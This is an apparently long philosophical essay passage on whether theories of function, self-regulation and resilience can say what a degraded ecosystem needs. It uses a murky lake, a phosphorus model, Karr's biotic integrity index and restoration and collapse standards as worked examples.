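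Her explanation is that functions stay the same when an ecosystem changes from one overall condition to another. Algae capture energy from light in any lake where they live, but they form mats only in nutrient-rich ones. She therefore adds a requirement to Cummins's theory. An organism's activity is a function only if the organism can perform it in every relevant condition in which the ecosystem contains that organism. Ecologists decide which conditions are relevant based on what is likely and what they want to study. A forest ecologist will consider a hotter or drier forest, but usually not the replacement of the forest by a shopping mall.

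Morrow's requirement makes the theory a better description of how ecologists talk, but it doesn't give the residents' association a standard. She notes that helping to maintain a degraded condition cannot be a function, because it does not happen in the healthy one. By the same reasoning, helping to maintain the clear condition doesn't seem to be a function either, because it does not happen in the murky one. That leaves activities such as growing roots and taking up nutrients, which plants carry out wherever they live.

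Morrow also does not think that a species malfunctions when the ecosystem around it deteriorates. Deer that strip a forest are browsing as they always have, but there are too many of them. Some plants add nitrogen to the soil wherever they grow, which is welcome in many places but has damaged native forests in Hawaii, where the soil was historically low in nitrogen. Morrow accepts that an ecosystem as a whole can be healthy or degraded, but she thinks that this judgment depends partly on human preferences.

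*Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function* (2025) argues against rejecting a theory for allowing too many functions. It holds that a functional description is adequate if it improves our understanding of the phenomenon under study. This is a sensible test for a scientist, who may well understand a murky lake better by asking what the bream contribute to it. But a description could pass this test and still not help someone decide whether removing the bream would help the lake.

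### What keeps the system going

Mossio and colleagues try to keep the standard that the causal-role theory gives up, without relying on evolutionary history. Their organisational theory starts from systems that help maintain the conditions they need to exist. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen. If it stopped doing these things, it would go out. An animal also helps maintain itself, but through many different organs, each of which depends on the animal it helps keep alive.

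On this theory, a part has a function if and only if three conditions are met. The part must help maintain the organisation of the system. That organisation must help produce and maintain the part. And the system must produce several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. The heart has a function because it circulates the blood that the whole body, including the heart, depends on. A flame has no parts with functions, since all its chemical reactions contribute to a single pattern. The theory also provides a standard, which Mossio and colleagues describe by saying "the activity of the system becomes its own norm", because the system has to work in a certain way or cease to exist.

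Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani applied this to ecosystems. Plants turn carbon from the air into leaves and stems, animals eat the plants, and decomposers break down what dies into nutrients that plants can use. Each group directs the flow of matter in its own way and depends on the others to keep it going. Their main example was the small pool of rainwater among the leaves of a bromeliad, a kind of tropical plant. Critics object that most ecosystems have no such clear boundary and that species move in and out of them. Defenders answer that only some of the influences on an ecosystem have to depend on one another, and that they can do so to varying degrees.

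The organisational theory suits the water plants very well. They hold down mud and use up nutrients, which helps keep the water clear, and clear water lets in the light they need. On this theory, keeping the water clear is therefore their function, and a plant bed that no longer does so is failing. It is the only one of the three theories that readily gives the residents' association the result it probably hoped for.

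But the murky lake also has a feedback loop. Without plants, the mud is easily stirred up and the water fleas have nowhere to hide from fish, so there are more algae. The algae block the light, which keeps the plants from returning. If that loop involves enough distinct parts, as it seems to, then blocking the light is a function of the algae.

Mossio and colleagues allow that the same individual can maintain itself in more than one way, and can sometimes make up for the loss of a part by changing to an organisation that doesn't need it. A lake that has lost its plants and turned murky may have done this, or the murky lake may be a different system that has replaced the clear one. In either case, the theory gives a standard for judging parts within each condition but no reason to prefer one condition to the other.

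Morrow's objection to the organisational theory matters especially for restoration. Earthworms have spread into North American forests that had none, where they eat the leaf litter and can change the whole forest. Eating litter works against the forest's existing organisation, so on the organisational theory it seems to become a function only once the forest has settled into a new condition. Morrow thinks it was a function all along. Similarly, waterweed newly planted in a murky lake works against the lake's existing organisation until the water turns clear. A helper who considered only that organisation would have to treat the plants as intruders.

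Some defenders of the ecological version admit that it cannot settle ethical questions by itself. A weak heart still performs its function, so judging whether a system works well requires a standard beyond the one that identifies its functions. For a society that depends on slavery and maintains itself through this kind of loop, they suggest that the good of the whole should include the good of its parts, which would rule out calling such a society good for itself. That seems right about slavery, but it doesn't help much with a lake that contains both ducks and bream, where what is good for one can be bad for the other.

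### The problem of scope

A chef's knife has a curved blade so that it can rock on the board, and a sharp edge for fine cuts. These parts have functions at least as clearly as a tree's roots do. If having parts with functions were enough to give a thing interests, the knife would have interests, and washing it by hand would be good for the knife itself. Philosophers call this the problem of scope, and many think it refutes the Function Argument.

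Flames and hurricanes pose a similar problem for anyone who bases interests on self-maintenance. Mossio and colleagues exclude them by requiring several distinct parts, but Moosavi reports that the philosopher Justin Garson offers panic disorder as a case that appears to meet this requirement. People with panic disorder often misread harmless bodily sensations as signs of danger. After an attack, they worry about having another and watch their bodies more closely, which makes another more likely. They also avoid the place where it happened, so they have fewer chances to learn that their fear was mistaken. Each part of the disorder helps keep it going, but supporting those parts doesn't help the patient. A murky lake might be like the disorder or like a healthy animal, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it maintains itself.

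Basl accepts that knives have interests. The usual way to avoid this conclusion is to say, as the philosopher Paul Taylor does, that a machine's goals derive from ours while a living thing's goals are its own. Basl and Sandler reply that living things can have derived goals too. People have bred sheep for human purposes, but a broken leg is still bad for the sheep. A person's ambitions may come from her parents and still be her own. Basl argues that the interests of artefacts don't matter morally by imagining the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines. She seems to have no duty to spare them. Moosavi agrees, but points out that we would expect the same if machines had no interests.

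Basl starts with facts about a thing's history and tries to derive a benefit from them. Moosavi's solution reverses this order. On the account she prefers, we can call something a function only if we assume that it does someone or something good. A car moves people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only moving people is its function, because that is the effect people want from it. A car that came into existence in a world without people could still move, but it would not be supposed to. On this view, functions are evidence that there is a beneficiary, but they do not create one.

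A function can benefit something other than the thing that has it, as a heart's pumping benefits the animal and a knife's sharpness benefits the cook. A tree's roots would still have the function of taking in water if no person or other creature had any use for the tree. Since that function does not depend on anyone outside the tree, Moosavi concludes that the tree itself must be the beneficiary. The same reasoning covers engineered organisms, such as Merino sheep, whose hearts beat for their own benefit even though they grow long wool for ours. She therefore counts the laboratory waterweed as a beneficiary, but not the knife.

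She acknowledges that the argument depends on a disputed theory, since many philosophers of biology want to define functions without mentioning value. She also grants that the charge of circularity has some merit, because the argument assumes from the start that functions have beneficiaries, but she thinks one can defend that assumption on independent grounds. Most importantly for a helper, the argument cannot independently establish which things have interests or what those interests are. It only shows people what they have already committed themselves to when they talk about functions.

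Moosavi develops her answer for artefacts and believes it also covers ecosystems. Applied to the water plants, it gives little support to the idea that the lake benefits from them. Keeping the water clear benefits the plants, the ducks and the swimmers, so there is no need to suppose that the lake benefits as well. If Morrow is right, ecologists who mention a plant's function in a lake often don't mean that it does anyone any good. Moosavi's inference from functions to a beneficiary would then fail for the roles of species in ecosystems, even if it works for roots and hearts.

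### Advice for the residents' association

Suppose the association is considering whether to clear its murky lake by removing most of the bream and planting waterweed. A helper who followed the selected-effects theory would consider each organism separately. Waterweed needs light, so clearing the water would be good for any waterweed still growing there. Bream feed by sifting through mud, so removing them would frustrate their ends, and the algae have ends too. The helper could describe all these gains and losses accurately and still not know what to do about the lake.

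A helper using the causal-role theory would first ask the association what it wants the lake to be able to do. If the answer is "stay clear enough for swimming", the helper can use the theory to identify which plants and animals affect the water's clarity and how they affect one another. This is useful, but the association chose the aim. If it had asked for a lake that holds as many bream as possible, the helper would have used the same method and recommended different measures.

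The organisational theory gives more definite advice, but the advice depends on the lake's current condition. While the lake was clear, a helper following the theory would have tried to keep it clear by protecting the plant beds and keeping out the fertiliser that feeds algae. Now that the plants have died and the lake is murky, the helper would try to keep it murky by protecting the algae and leaving the bream alone, because they maintain the existing organisation.

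## Can self-regulation tell us what a system needs?

A helper might do better to look less at a system's parts and more at what the whole system keeps steady. A healthy person's temperature stays near 37°C in cool and warm rooms because the body makes or sheds heat as needed. Physiologists call this tendency to bring certain variables back within limits after a disturbance self-regulation, or homeostasis. A blanket helps somebody who has fallen into icy water because it brings their temperature back towards 37°C. On the homeostatic proposal, an action helps a system if it keeps the system's key variables within the limits to which the system itself tends to return them, and harms the system if it pushes them outside those limits.

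Defining needs by self-regulation would work for systems without preferences, and it would avoid some of the problems with defining them by function. Evolutionary history would make no difference, so the laboratory waterweed and its wild twin would need the same things. No one would have to decide what each part is for. A steward could in principle find out what a lake needs by disturbing it slightly and measuring how it responds.

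### Essential variables

In *Design for a Brain*, the English psychiatrist Ashby (1952) made the idea precise. He wanted to explain how a brain that works mechanically can produce behaviour that suits an animal's circumstances. He observed that some of an animal's variables matter far more to its survival than others. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. The variables that matter most are also closely linked. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops too, its body cools to room temperature, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. Ashby called variables of this kind essential variables. An animal survives as long as they all stay within certain limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits.

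Blood sugar is one of Ashby's examples. If it falls below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues starve, and if it rises above about 0.18 per cent, other damage follows. When the level drops to about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal also becomes hungry. When the level rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the liver and muscles remove sugar from the blood, and the kidneys excrete some. Ashby thought learned behaviour works the same way. A kitten that has never seen a fire may walk into it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns down and farther away as it flares up, keeping its skin at a comfortable temperature. Ashby also went through a motor car part by part to show that its roof, springs and brakes each protect some essential variable of the passengers.

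Ashby's account gives a helper a good deal to work with, at least for animals. But its limits are set by what the animal needs to survive, and regulation is good because it keeps the animal within them. His kitten can burn itself at the same temperature before and after it learns to keep its distance from the fire. Someone with a fever may shiver until their temperature reaches 39°C and then hold it there. This doesn't show whether the fever is dangerous, so a doctor has to ask what 39°C will do to the patient.

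Ashby said that naming a species fixes which variables are essential and what their limits are. This is easy enough for a horse, and he remarked that live horses and dead ones "fetch quite different prices in the market". A lake belongs to no species, and it isn't obvious what would count as its death. Ashby also described a way to find essential variables without such knowledge. An observer starts the system from many different conditions and sees which large changes fade and which grow until the system has become "something very different from what it was originally". This method could be applied to a lake, but also to a ball in a bowl, which presumably doesn't need anything.

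### The ball in the bowl

A ball released on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom and returns there if nudged. In a sense it regulates its position, but hardly anybody thinks that the ball needs to be at the bottom or that we help it by putting it there. Defenders of the homeostatic proposal have to explain how a sick animal is different.

Ashby did not exclude simple objects, such as a ball in a bowl, from his account of stability. He pointed out that a pendulum pushed to either side develops a force towards the centre, and he called the behaviour of any stable system "goal-seeking". The only part of his theory that might exclude the ball is the link between essential variables and survival. But the ball seems to pass his test for finding essential variables. A small push fades away, while a push that carries it over the rim leaves it on the floor, in a very different condition.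 The ball has no survival to protect, but we have to know that already, because the test does not show it.

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed systems without referring to minds, and he proposed three conditions. The process must be plastic, able to reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes. It must be persistent, so that the system adjusts when something threatens to prevent the result. And the variables that control it must be independent over their normal range, so that any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, illustrates these conditions with the mechanisms that keep the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent.

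A ball in a bowl is plastic and persistent, so Nagel needed the third condition to exclude it. The law of gravity and the shape of the bowl determine how the force that returns the ball depends on its distance from the bottom. In a steam engine with a governor, two spinning weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the weights. The two are linked only because someone built the link, and for Nagel this was why the engine is directed at a certain speed while the ball is not directed at the bottom.

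In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries several ways of making the third condition precise and finds counterexamples to each. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, since its length varies with the temperature and its weight does not. If two independent forces must restore the system, the pendulum qualifies when it has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood, because each responds only to the blood and not to the other.

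Nagel's later version requires that the system itself, rather than the laws of nature alone, bring about the balance between disturbing and restoring forces. Bedau answers that a bowl with a marble in it does this too. If we slice off the bowl's sides, the marble no longer returns, just as the engine no longer holds its speed without the governor. Making the machinery more complicated doesn't help either. He imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

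Nagel was not sure that a sharp line separates goal-directed systems from other systems. In a passage from his 1961 book that Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, he points out that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were directed at goals. He considered it at least an open question whether the distinction always has an objective basis, or whether the same system can fall on either side depending on how we look at it.

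Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because it doesn't benefit from its behaviour. He imagines an animal whose sense of balance comes from a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The marble rolls as before, but the bowl is now part of a goal-directed system because the rolling benefits the animal. By contrast, a whirlpool in an emptying bath needs a constant supply of water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the whirlpool, which has no interests of its own.

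If he is right, goals are like functions on Moosavi's account, and we have to assume a beneficiary before we can identify them. We then could not use regulation to identify the benefit. But his diagnosis is not the only possible one. A thermostat that keeps heating an abandoned house benefits nobody, yet most people would still say it is regulating the temperature. Whirlpools, flames and hurricanes are a problem for the proposal whatever we say about goals, because what sustains them does not seem to help them.

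Flint, by contrast, counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, although it keeps water in the bottle, because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. Adding a robot that carries the ball over barriers makes the ball's system stronger, because it can then cope with more kinds of disturbance. A tree is much more robust still, and some trees regrow after being cut off at the base.

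Flint could reasonably treat the difference as one of degree, because the aim was to describe optimization, not to say what benefits anything. But Shah came to think that "help X" means something when X is an optimizing system. Taken literally, this would mean that lifting the ball over a pebble helps the valley and ball, if only slightly. It would also make the robot's system a better candidate for help than the ball alone, though adding the robot has not given the ball anything to gain. Dovetail, an agent theory research group, distinguishes agents from balls in valleys by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about the changes. This excludes the ball, but also the lake and perhaps the tree, and it brings back the idea of agency that Flint had hoped to do without.

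### A lake with two resting points

Even if a lake's self-regulation is the kind that matters, the helper still has to know which limits to protect, because some lakes can return to more than one condition.

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, studied this with a model that follows a single quantity, the phosphorus in the water. Phosphorus feeds algae, so a lake with little of it tends to be clear and a lake with a lot tends to be turbid. With the units chosen to keep the formula simple, the model can be written as

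dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and dx/dt is its rate of change. The term a is the phosphorus that flows in, mainly from farmland and sewage. The term bx is the phosphorus that flows out or sinks into the mud, which is proportional to the amount present. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the mud. Hardly any returns when there is little phosphorus in the water, but the mud releases much more when decaying algae have left the bottom short of oxygen. The release rises steeply around x = 0.5 and then levels off, because the mud can release only a limited amount at a time.

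In a hypothetical lake, a is 3/65 and b is 32/65. The lake is at rest when gains equal losses, which happens at three values of x. At x = 0.125, inflow adds 3/65 and the mud adds 1/65, while the water loses 4/65. At x = 1.5, inflow adds 3/65 and the mud adds 45/65, while the water loses 48/65. At x = 0.5, the gains are 3/65 and 13/65 and the loss is 16/65, but this balance is unstable. If the lake has slightly less phosphorus, losses exceed gains and x falls to 0.125. If it has slightly more, x rises to 1.5. The lake therefore has a clear state at 0.125, a turbid state at 1.5 and a threshold between them at 0.5.

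Now suppose that the residents' association persuades every farmer and sewage works to stop releasing phosphorus altogether, so that a falls to zero. Setting x aside as a common factor, the resting points are the solutions of b(1 + x²) = x, which are about 0.84 and 1.19. The turbid lake, which started at 1.5, declines to 1.19 and stays there. The mud now supplies all the phosphorus that the water loses. (In a lake that was already clear, phosphorus would fall to zero.)

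Carpenter and his co-authors distinguish lakes that recover as the inflow is reduced, lakes that recover only after an extreme reduction, and lakes that no reduction can restore. In this version of the model, the value of b determines a lake's type. If b is above about 0.65, the lake has only one resting point for any given inflow. Between 0.5 and 0.65, it can have two stable states, but a large enough cut in inflow brings it back. Below 0.5, a turbid lake can remain turbid even with no inflow. The illustrative lake has a b of about 0.49, just inside the irreversible group. Its residents could still clear it by other means. If they removed slightly more than two thirds of the phosphorus from the water at once, the lake would return to the clear state by itself. They could also eliminate the turbid state by permanently increasing the rate of loss by about 12 per cent, for instance by flushing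 the lake.

Shagawa Lake in Minnesota provides some evidence that real lakes can resist a cut in phosphorus in this way. According to the Resilience Alliance, a research network, a new wastewater treatment plant reduced phosphorus from all outside sources by 80 per cent in 1973. In 1981, the lake's water still lacked oxygen because its sediment continued to supply phosphorus. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe the general pattern: phosphorus that builds up in the mud makes it easier for a lake to turn turbid and harder for it to become clear again.

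Shagawa shows that phosphorus from the sediment can delay recovery for years, but eight years is not long enough to show that the turbid condition was permanent, because a slowly recovering lake can look much the same. If we raise b in the illustration to 0.52, the damage becomes reversible, but after an 80 per cent cut in the inflow, the turbid lake still takes nearly 50 units of time to fall from its resting point of about 1.29 to 0.3, whereas a small disturbance to the clear lake halves in less than three. The Shagawa study also compares the lake only with its own past, not with an untreated lake.

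The homeostatic proposal faces this difficulty even if the turbid state does not last for ever. As long as both states are stable, the lake returns after a small disturbance to 0.125 in one state and to 1.5 in the other. A steward who tests a clear lake by stirring in a little phosphorus will conclude that the lake needs clear water. If a flood later washes in enough fertiliser to push the lake past the threshold, a steward who repeats the test will conclude that it needs turbid water.

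The definitions don't remove the ambiguity. Ashby insisted that we must mark out a region before asking whether a system is stable within it. Phosphorus above 0.5 counts as a failure of regulation if that region lies around the clear state, while phosphorus below 0.5 does if it lies around the turbid state. Flint allows a system to have several target configurations, like a ball in a valley with more than one low point. On that reading, both states belong to the lake's target set, so the lake does equally well in either. He also says that a system "dies" when it moves beyond the rim of its basin. If we count the clear lake as a system of its own, it died in the flood, but by the same reasoning the residents' association would be killing the turbid lake.

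### Which state is more resilient?

Someone might suggest that the lake needs whichever of its states is more resilient, and that a helper should support that state. Resilience measures how well a system keeps or regains its condition.

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two meanings of resilience. Engineering resilience is how quickly a system returns after a small disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it moves to a different state. In the illustration, the clear state is more resilient in the first sense and the turbid state in the second. Close to a resting point, a disturbance shrinks at a rate of b − 2x/(1 + x²)², which is about 0.25 for the clear state and 0.21 for the turbid one. A small disturbance therefore halves in about 2.8 units of time when the lake is clear and 3.3 when it is turbid. But the clear lake is 0.375 from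 the threshold, while the turbid lake is 1.0 away.

Even the distance to the threshold depends on how we measure it. The turbid lake is farther away in absolute terms but nearer in proportional terms, because its phosphorus has to fall to a third before the lake changes state, while the clear lake's has to quadruple. The absolute measure would be more relevant if storms each washed in a fixed amount of phosphorus, and the proportional one if a treatment removed a fixed share.

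Holling's ecological resilience usually also covers lasting changes in conditions, such as farmers using more fertiliser every year or a dam slowing the flow through the lake. If the inflow rises by about 41 per cent and stays there, the clear state disappears and the lake becomes turbid. No lasting cut in the inflow will make the turbid state disappear. If we change the rate of loss instead, the clear state survives a fall of almost 15 per cent, but the turbid state survives a rise of only about 11 per cent.

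| What we measure | Clear state | Turbid state | More resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of return after a small disturbance | 0.25 | 0.21 | Clear |
| One-off change needed to reach the threshold | Add 0.375 | Remove 1.0 | Turbid |
| The same change as a proportion | Multiply by 4 | Divide by 3 | Clear |
| Lasting change in inflow that the state survives | Rise of about 41% | Any cut | Turbid |
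| Lasting change in the rate of loss that the state survives | Fall of about 15% | Rise of about 11% | Clear |

Other values of a and b would give other numbers, and in some lakes all the measures might agree, but they don't have to. Ecologists ask "resilience of what, to what?" before measuring resilience, and a steward has to do the same. If the association fears heavier fertiliser use, it should worry about how easily the clear state could disappear. An angling club that likes the bream might worry about a plan to flush the lake. Each can calculate how resilient its preferred state is to the change it fears, but only after deciding which state it wants to keep.

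There is also no general reason to think a more resilient state is better for the system. Panic disorder, for example, can be resilient. If the measures had all favoured the turbid lake, the association would have learned that the lake would be difficult to clear, not that it was better off turbid.

### Self-maintenance and continued existence

A defender of the proposal could borrow from the organisational theory of function and argue that we have been measuring the wrong thing. Perhaps a steward should prefer the state in which the lake does more to maintain itself. That would give the theory a way it lacked to compare one organisation with another.

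In the model, the share of phosphorus that comes from the lake's own mud is a rough measure of how far the lake maintains itself. In the clear state, the mud supplies 1/65 of a unit out of the 4/65 that enter the water, or a quarter. In the turbid state, it supplies 45 of every 48 units, or about 94 per cent. By this measure, the turbid lake maintains itself far more than the clear one, which depends mostly on phosphorus from outside. If the inflow is cut to zero, the turbid lake continues on its own supply, while the clear lake eventually runs out of phosphorus.

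The defender will probably object, fairly, that recycled phosphorus is a poor measure of self-maintenance, because the model leaves out the plants and animals that help to keep a clear lake clear. If we count the different kinds of organism that help to sustain each other, a clear shallow lake may well score higher than a turbid one. But turbid lakes usually grow more algae, so counting the total amount of living matter could reverse the result again. Somebody still has to choose what to count, although self-regulation was supposed to spare us that choice, and a person who already wants clear water can easily prefer the count that favours it.

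A more promising reply, which goes back to Ashby, is to restrict the key variables to those the system needs to continue to exist. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby's theory, explains that if an organism's essential variables leave their viable limits, it faces "disintegration and/or loss of identity". A person whose blood sugar falls too far dies rather than settling into another stable state, so there is no rival set of limits to consider. The restriction also avoids the fever problem, since a doctor can ask whether the patient would survive at 39°C without treating that temperature as good merely because the body maintains it.

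Asking what the lake needs to continue existing doesn't help us choose between its two states, because it exists in both. At x = 1.5 it is still a body of water with fish and algae in it, and we would still call it the same lake. We could define the lake by its clarity, so that it ceases to exist when the water turns turbid, but we could just as well define it by its turbidity. An ecologist might choose the condition the lake was in a century ago, as many restorers do, but that standard comes from the lake's history and not from how it regulates itself.

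The reply works better for changes that would end both states. A lake needs water, so draining it would destroy it whether it was clear or turbid. It also needs a basin, and filling that in to build a car park would destroy the lake rather than move it to another stable state. The living community needs some phosphorus because algae and plants cannot grow without it, so even an association that likes clear water shouldn't aim for x = 0. A steward could protect all three without deciding whether to remove the bream.

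## How do ecologists decide which state of an ecosystem is better?

People who manage lakes and forests usually choose a reference state, such as the place's own past or a similar place that people have disturbed less, and treat the ecosystem as better off the closer it gets to that state. They rarely try to work out what an ecosystem needs from how it regulates itself. With a reference, they know what to measure and when to stop. But somebody has to choose the reference, and the same change can count as an improvement under one choice and as damage under another.

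### Karr's index of biotic integrity

In the 1970s, American regulators judged streams mainly by the chemicals in the water. Routine sampling can miss a short spill, and chemical tests do not detect a damaged stream bed or warm water from a power station. In *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* (1981), the ecologist James Karr proposed examining the fish instead, because they respond to all of these problems.

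In a small stream, a crew nets the fish along about 100 metres and identifies them, usually on the spot. A biologist then calculates twelve measures. Seven describe the kinds of fish: the number of species, the presence of species that cannot tolerate disturbance, the variety of darters, of suckers and of sunfish, the share of green sunfish (a hardy species that often takes over damaged streams), and the share of hybrids. The other five are the total number of fish, the shares that are omnivores, insect-eating minnows and top predators, and the share with disease or deformities.

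The biologist compares each measure with what they would expect in a similar stream without human influence, and gives it a plus, a zero or a minus. Karr offered rough limits for some measures. For example, a sample with fewer than 20 per cent omnivores is good, and one with more than 45 per cent is badly degraded. A plus is worth 5 points, a zero 3 and a minus 1, so the total lies between 12 and 60. Streams that score 57 or more are "excellent", and those that score 23 or less are "very poor".

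| Site | Pluses | Zeros | Minuses | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Creek, Illinois | 11 | 1 | 0 | 58 | Excellent |
| Wertz Woods, Indiana | 7 | 2 | 3 | 44 | Fair |
| Station 6, Indiana | 4 | 2 | 6 | 32 | Poor |
| Station 240, Illinois | 3 | 4 | 5 | 32 | Poor |

Wertz Woods and Station 6 are small streams of similar size in the same farming district, but Wertz Woods has kept its natural channel beside a patch of woodland. The crew found nine species and 122 fish there, compared with six species and 63 fish at Station 6. Omnivores made up 16 per cent of the fish at Wertz Woods and 57 per cent at Station 6. Another crew could check these figures by netting the same streams.

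Nobody could check the points in that way, and Karr said he had assigned them "arbitrarily". The choice of points doesn't affect the comparison between the two Indiana streams, because Wertz Woods comes out ahead on any scale that ranks a plus above a zero and a zero above a minus. But it does affect Station 6 and Station 240, which tie at 32. With the same fish, Station 6 would lead by 30 to 28 if a zero were worth 2 points instead of 3, and Station 240 would lead by 36 to 34 if it were worth 4.

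The grades depend on what the biologist expects to find. Karr gave Wertz Woods a plus for having nine species but gave another headwater site near Chicago only a zero for having sixteen, presumably because he expected more there. He called defining this baseline "a key problem". In many parts of North America it was difficult or impossible to find a stream with an excellent fish community, so he relied on trained biologists who knew the local fish. Later designers of such indices have often used the least disturbed sites in a region as their reference. If farmers have altered every stream in the region, a top grade means only that a stream is among the least altered.

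Some of the measures are also defined in a way that favours streams with less human influence. Karr identified the intolerant species as those that decline first as human influence increases, so a stream that keeps them scores well partly because it resembles a stream without people. A river manager or an AI conservation planning tool that maximised the score would also be maximising that resemblance.

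Karr did give a reason for wanting it. He thought the best test of a water body was how well it provides for beneficial uses "as defined by society", including uses that people may want in the future. A stream that can support a balanced community of fish can probably support most of these uses. That is a good reason for a water agency to use the index, but it concerns what the stream can do for people. The fish are used to measure that, and the argument doesn't depend on the stream itself benefiting.

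### The restorers' reference model

Restorers need to know what to aim for as well as how a site is doing now. The Society for Ecological Restoration's *International Restoration Standards* (second edition, 2019) call for a reference model, which ideally describes the condition the site would be in if nobody had degraded it. This may differ from its historical condition, since the site would have changed anyway.

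Restorers estimate what a site would be like without the damage by surveying several similar, little-damaged sites and adding historical records, local knowledge and predictions of future change. They describe this reference model under six headings: the absence of threats, physical conditions such as soil and water, species composition, the structure of the community, ecological functions such as nutrient cycling, and exchanges with the surrounding landscape. They then give the damaged site up to five stars under each heading, according to how closely it resembles the model. In the Society's sample scale, a site with about 60 per cent of the model's characteristic native species ranks below one with more than 80 per cent.

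Restorers make the choices earlier, when they decide what counts as degradation. Indigenous people in North America burned many forest clearings to keep them open, and European farmers created hay meadows rich in wildflowers by mowing them for centuries. The Society accepts such places as native ecosystems and suitable references, even though people shaped them. Where burning or mowing has stopped, it can count the lack of human interference as the damage. A formal botanical garden does not qualify as a reference, because a reference must resemble the region's native ecosystems in its species and the way it works. That is a reasonable test for people who want to conserve native species, but a meadow that is turning back into forest has no evident stake in whether it meets that test.

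The Society illustrates its approach with an imaginary project in British Columbia, where grazing has damaged two small oak woodlands, a meadow and a lake. The restorers want more than 90 per cent of the reference site's native woodland plants within 15 years, and two lost bird species breeding again within 10 years. They also want the lake clean enough for swimming and well stocked with trout within 5 years. The lake's target therefore reflects what the neighbours would like to do there as well as what might have lived there. Similarly, when the original conditions have gone, managers look for another native ecosystem that would be "feasible and desirable" to restore. Ecologists can investigate whether a project is feasible, but they have no special authority on whether it is desirable.

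In June 2026, the Society published a third edition of its standards. The environmental news site Mongabay, in *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026), reports that the new edition keeps a refined version of the five stars and asks restorers to bring about recovery as well as avoid harm. The lead author, George Gann, recalled that the first edition was partly a response to projects with a single narrow target. A project that aims only to store carbon can end up planting one kind of tree. Assessing projects under six headings makes that mistake less likely, because a plantation would do badly on species and structure, but restorers still have to choose a reference. The standards also caution that the number of stars is not a verdict on a project, since some sites can never fully recover.

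### When has an ecosystem collapsed?

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, adopted a similar list for ecosystems in 2014. Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues (2013) proposed five criteria for it in *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*. Assessors look at how fast an ecosystem's area is shrinking, whether the area is small and still under threat, how far its physical environment has deteriorated, and how far the interactions among its species have broken down. If they can, they also calculate the probability that the ecosystem will collapse. Collapse is meant to be the counterpart of a species going extinct.

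According to IUCN's *RLE glossary*, an ecosystem has collapsed when every occurrence of it has moved outside its natural range of variation in composition, structure and function. Many of its species may still be there, but in different proportions and interacting in different ways. Assessors can often measure such changes quite well, but first they have to decide what the ecosystem is. Nicholson (2024), in *Overview of the Red List of Ecosystem and the Global biodiversity*, notes that the assessor defines it to suit the purpose and scale of the assessment. The residents' murky lake has left its natural range if it is classed as one of the "clear shallow lakes with plants", but it may not have if it is classed simply as one of the "shallow lakes" and such lakes have always switched between their two stable states.

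Assessors also have to decide which losses matter. Keith and colleagues considered biodiversity, ecological functions and the services ecosystems provide to people. They chose biodiversity because the three can conflict. For example, a change that improves a service may drive out species. They acknowledged that deciding whether a change in function is good or bad for conservation often involves "local value judgements", but called the loss of an ecosystem's characteristic native species "unambiguously negative for conservation goals". The claim about species is surely right, but only because conserving them is one of those goals. Nicholson adds that the ecosystem that replaces a collapsed one can also be valuable.

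Ecologists can also choose the zero point of a scale. *Balancing the books of nature by accounting for ecosystem condition* describes a project to restore woodland on former farmland, in which the researchers chose fallow cropland to represent collapsed woodland. They wanted a common starting point for restoration, since even cropland has some of the features they were measuring. Suppose that intact woodland has 50 native plant species, fallow cropland 10 and a restored site 30. The restored site is 60 per cent of the way to woodland if zero means no native plant species, but 50 per cent if zero means fallow cropland.

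Evidence can improve some of these decisions. For example, the Red List's thresholds are evenly spaced, but *Strengthening the Scientific Basis of Ecosystem Collapse Risk Assessments* cites research suggesting that large ecosystems change disproportionately fast once they start to collapse. If that is right, evenly spaced thresholds may misrepresent the risk, which is a reason to move them. No similar finding could show that Keith and colleagues should have chosen ecosystem services instead of biodiversity, because that choice depended on the list's purpose.

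### What evidence of recovery can show

Restoration often achieves partial recovery. The Society for Ecological Restoration says that skilled restorers have succeeded at many sites where others thought recovery impossible. It also warns that losses of biodiversity and functioning can continue for a long time before a site fully recovers, and that ecologists have significant gaps in their knowledge of how well many treatments work. Kripal Singh, a plant and soil ecologist who did not help write the society's standards, told Mongabay that every project succeeds to some degree on some attributes.

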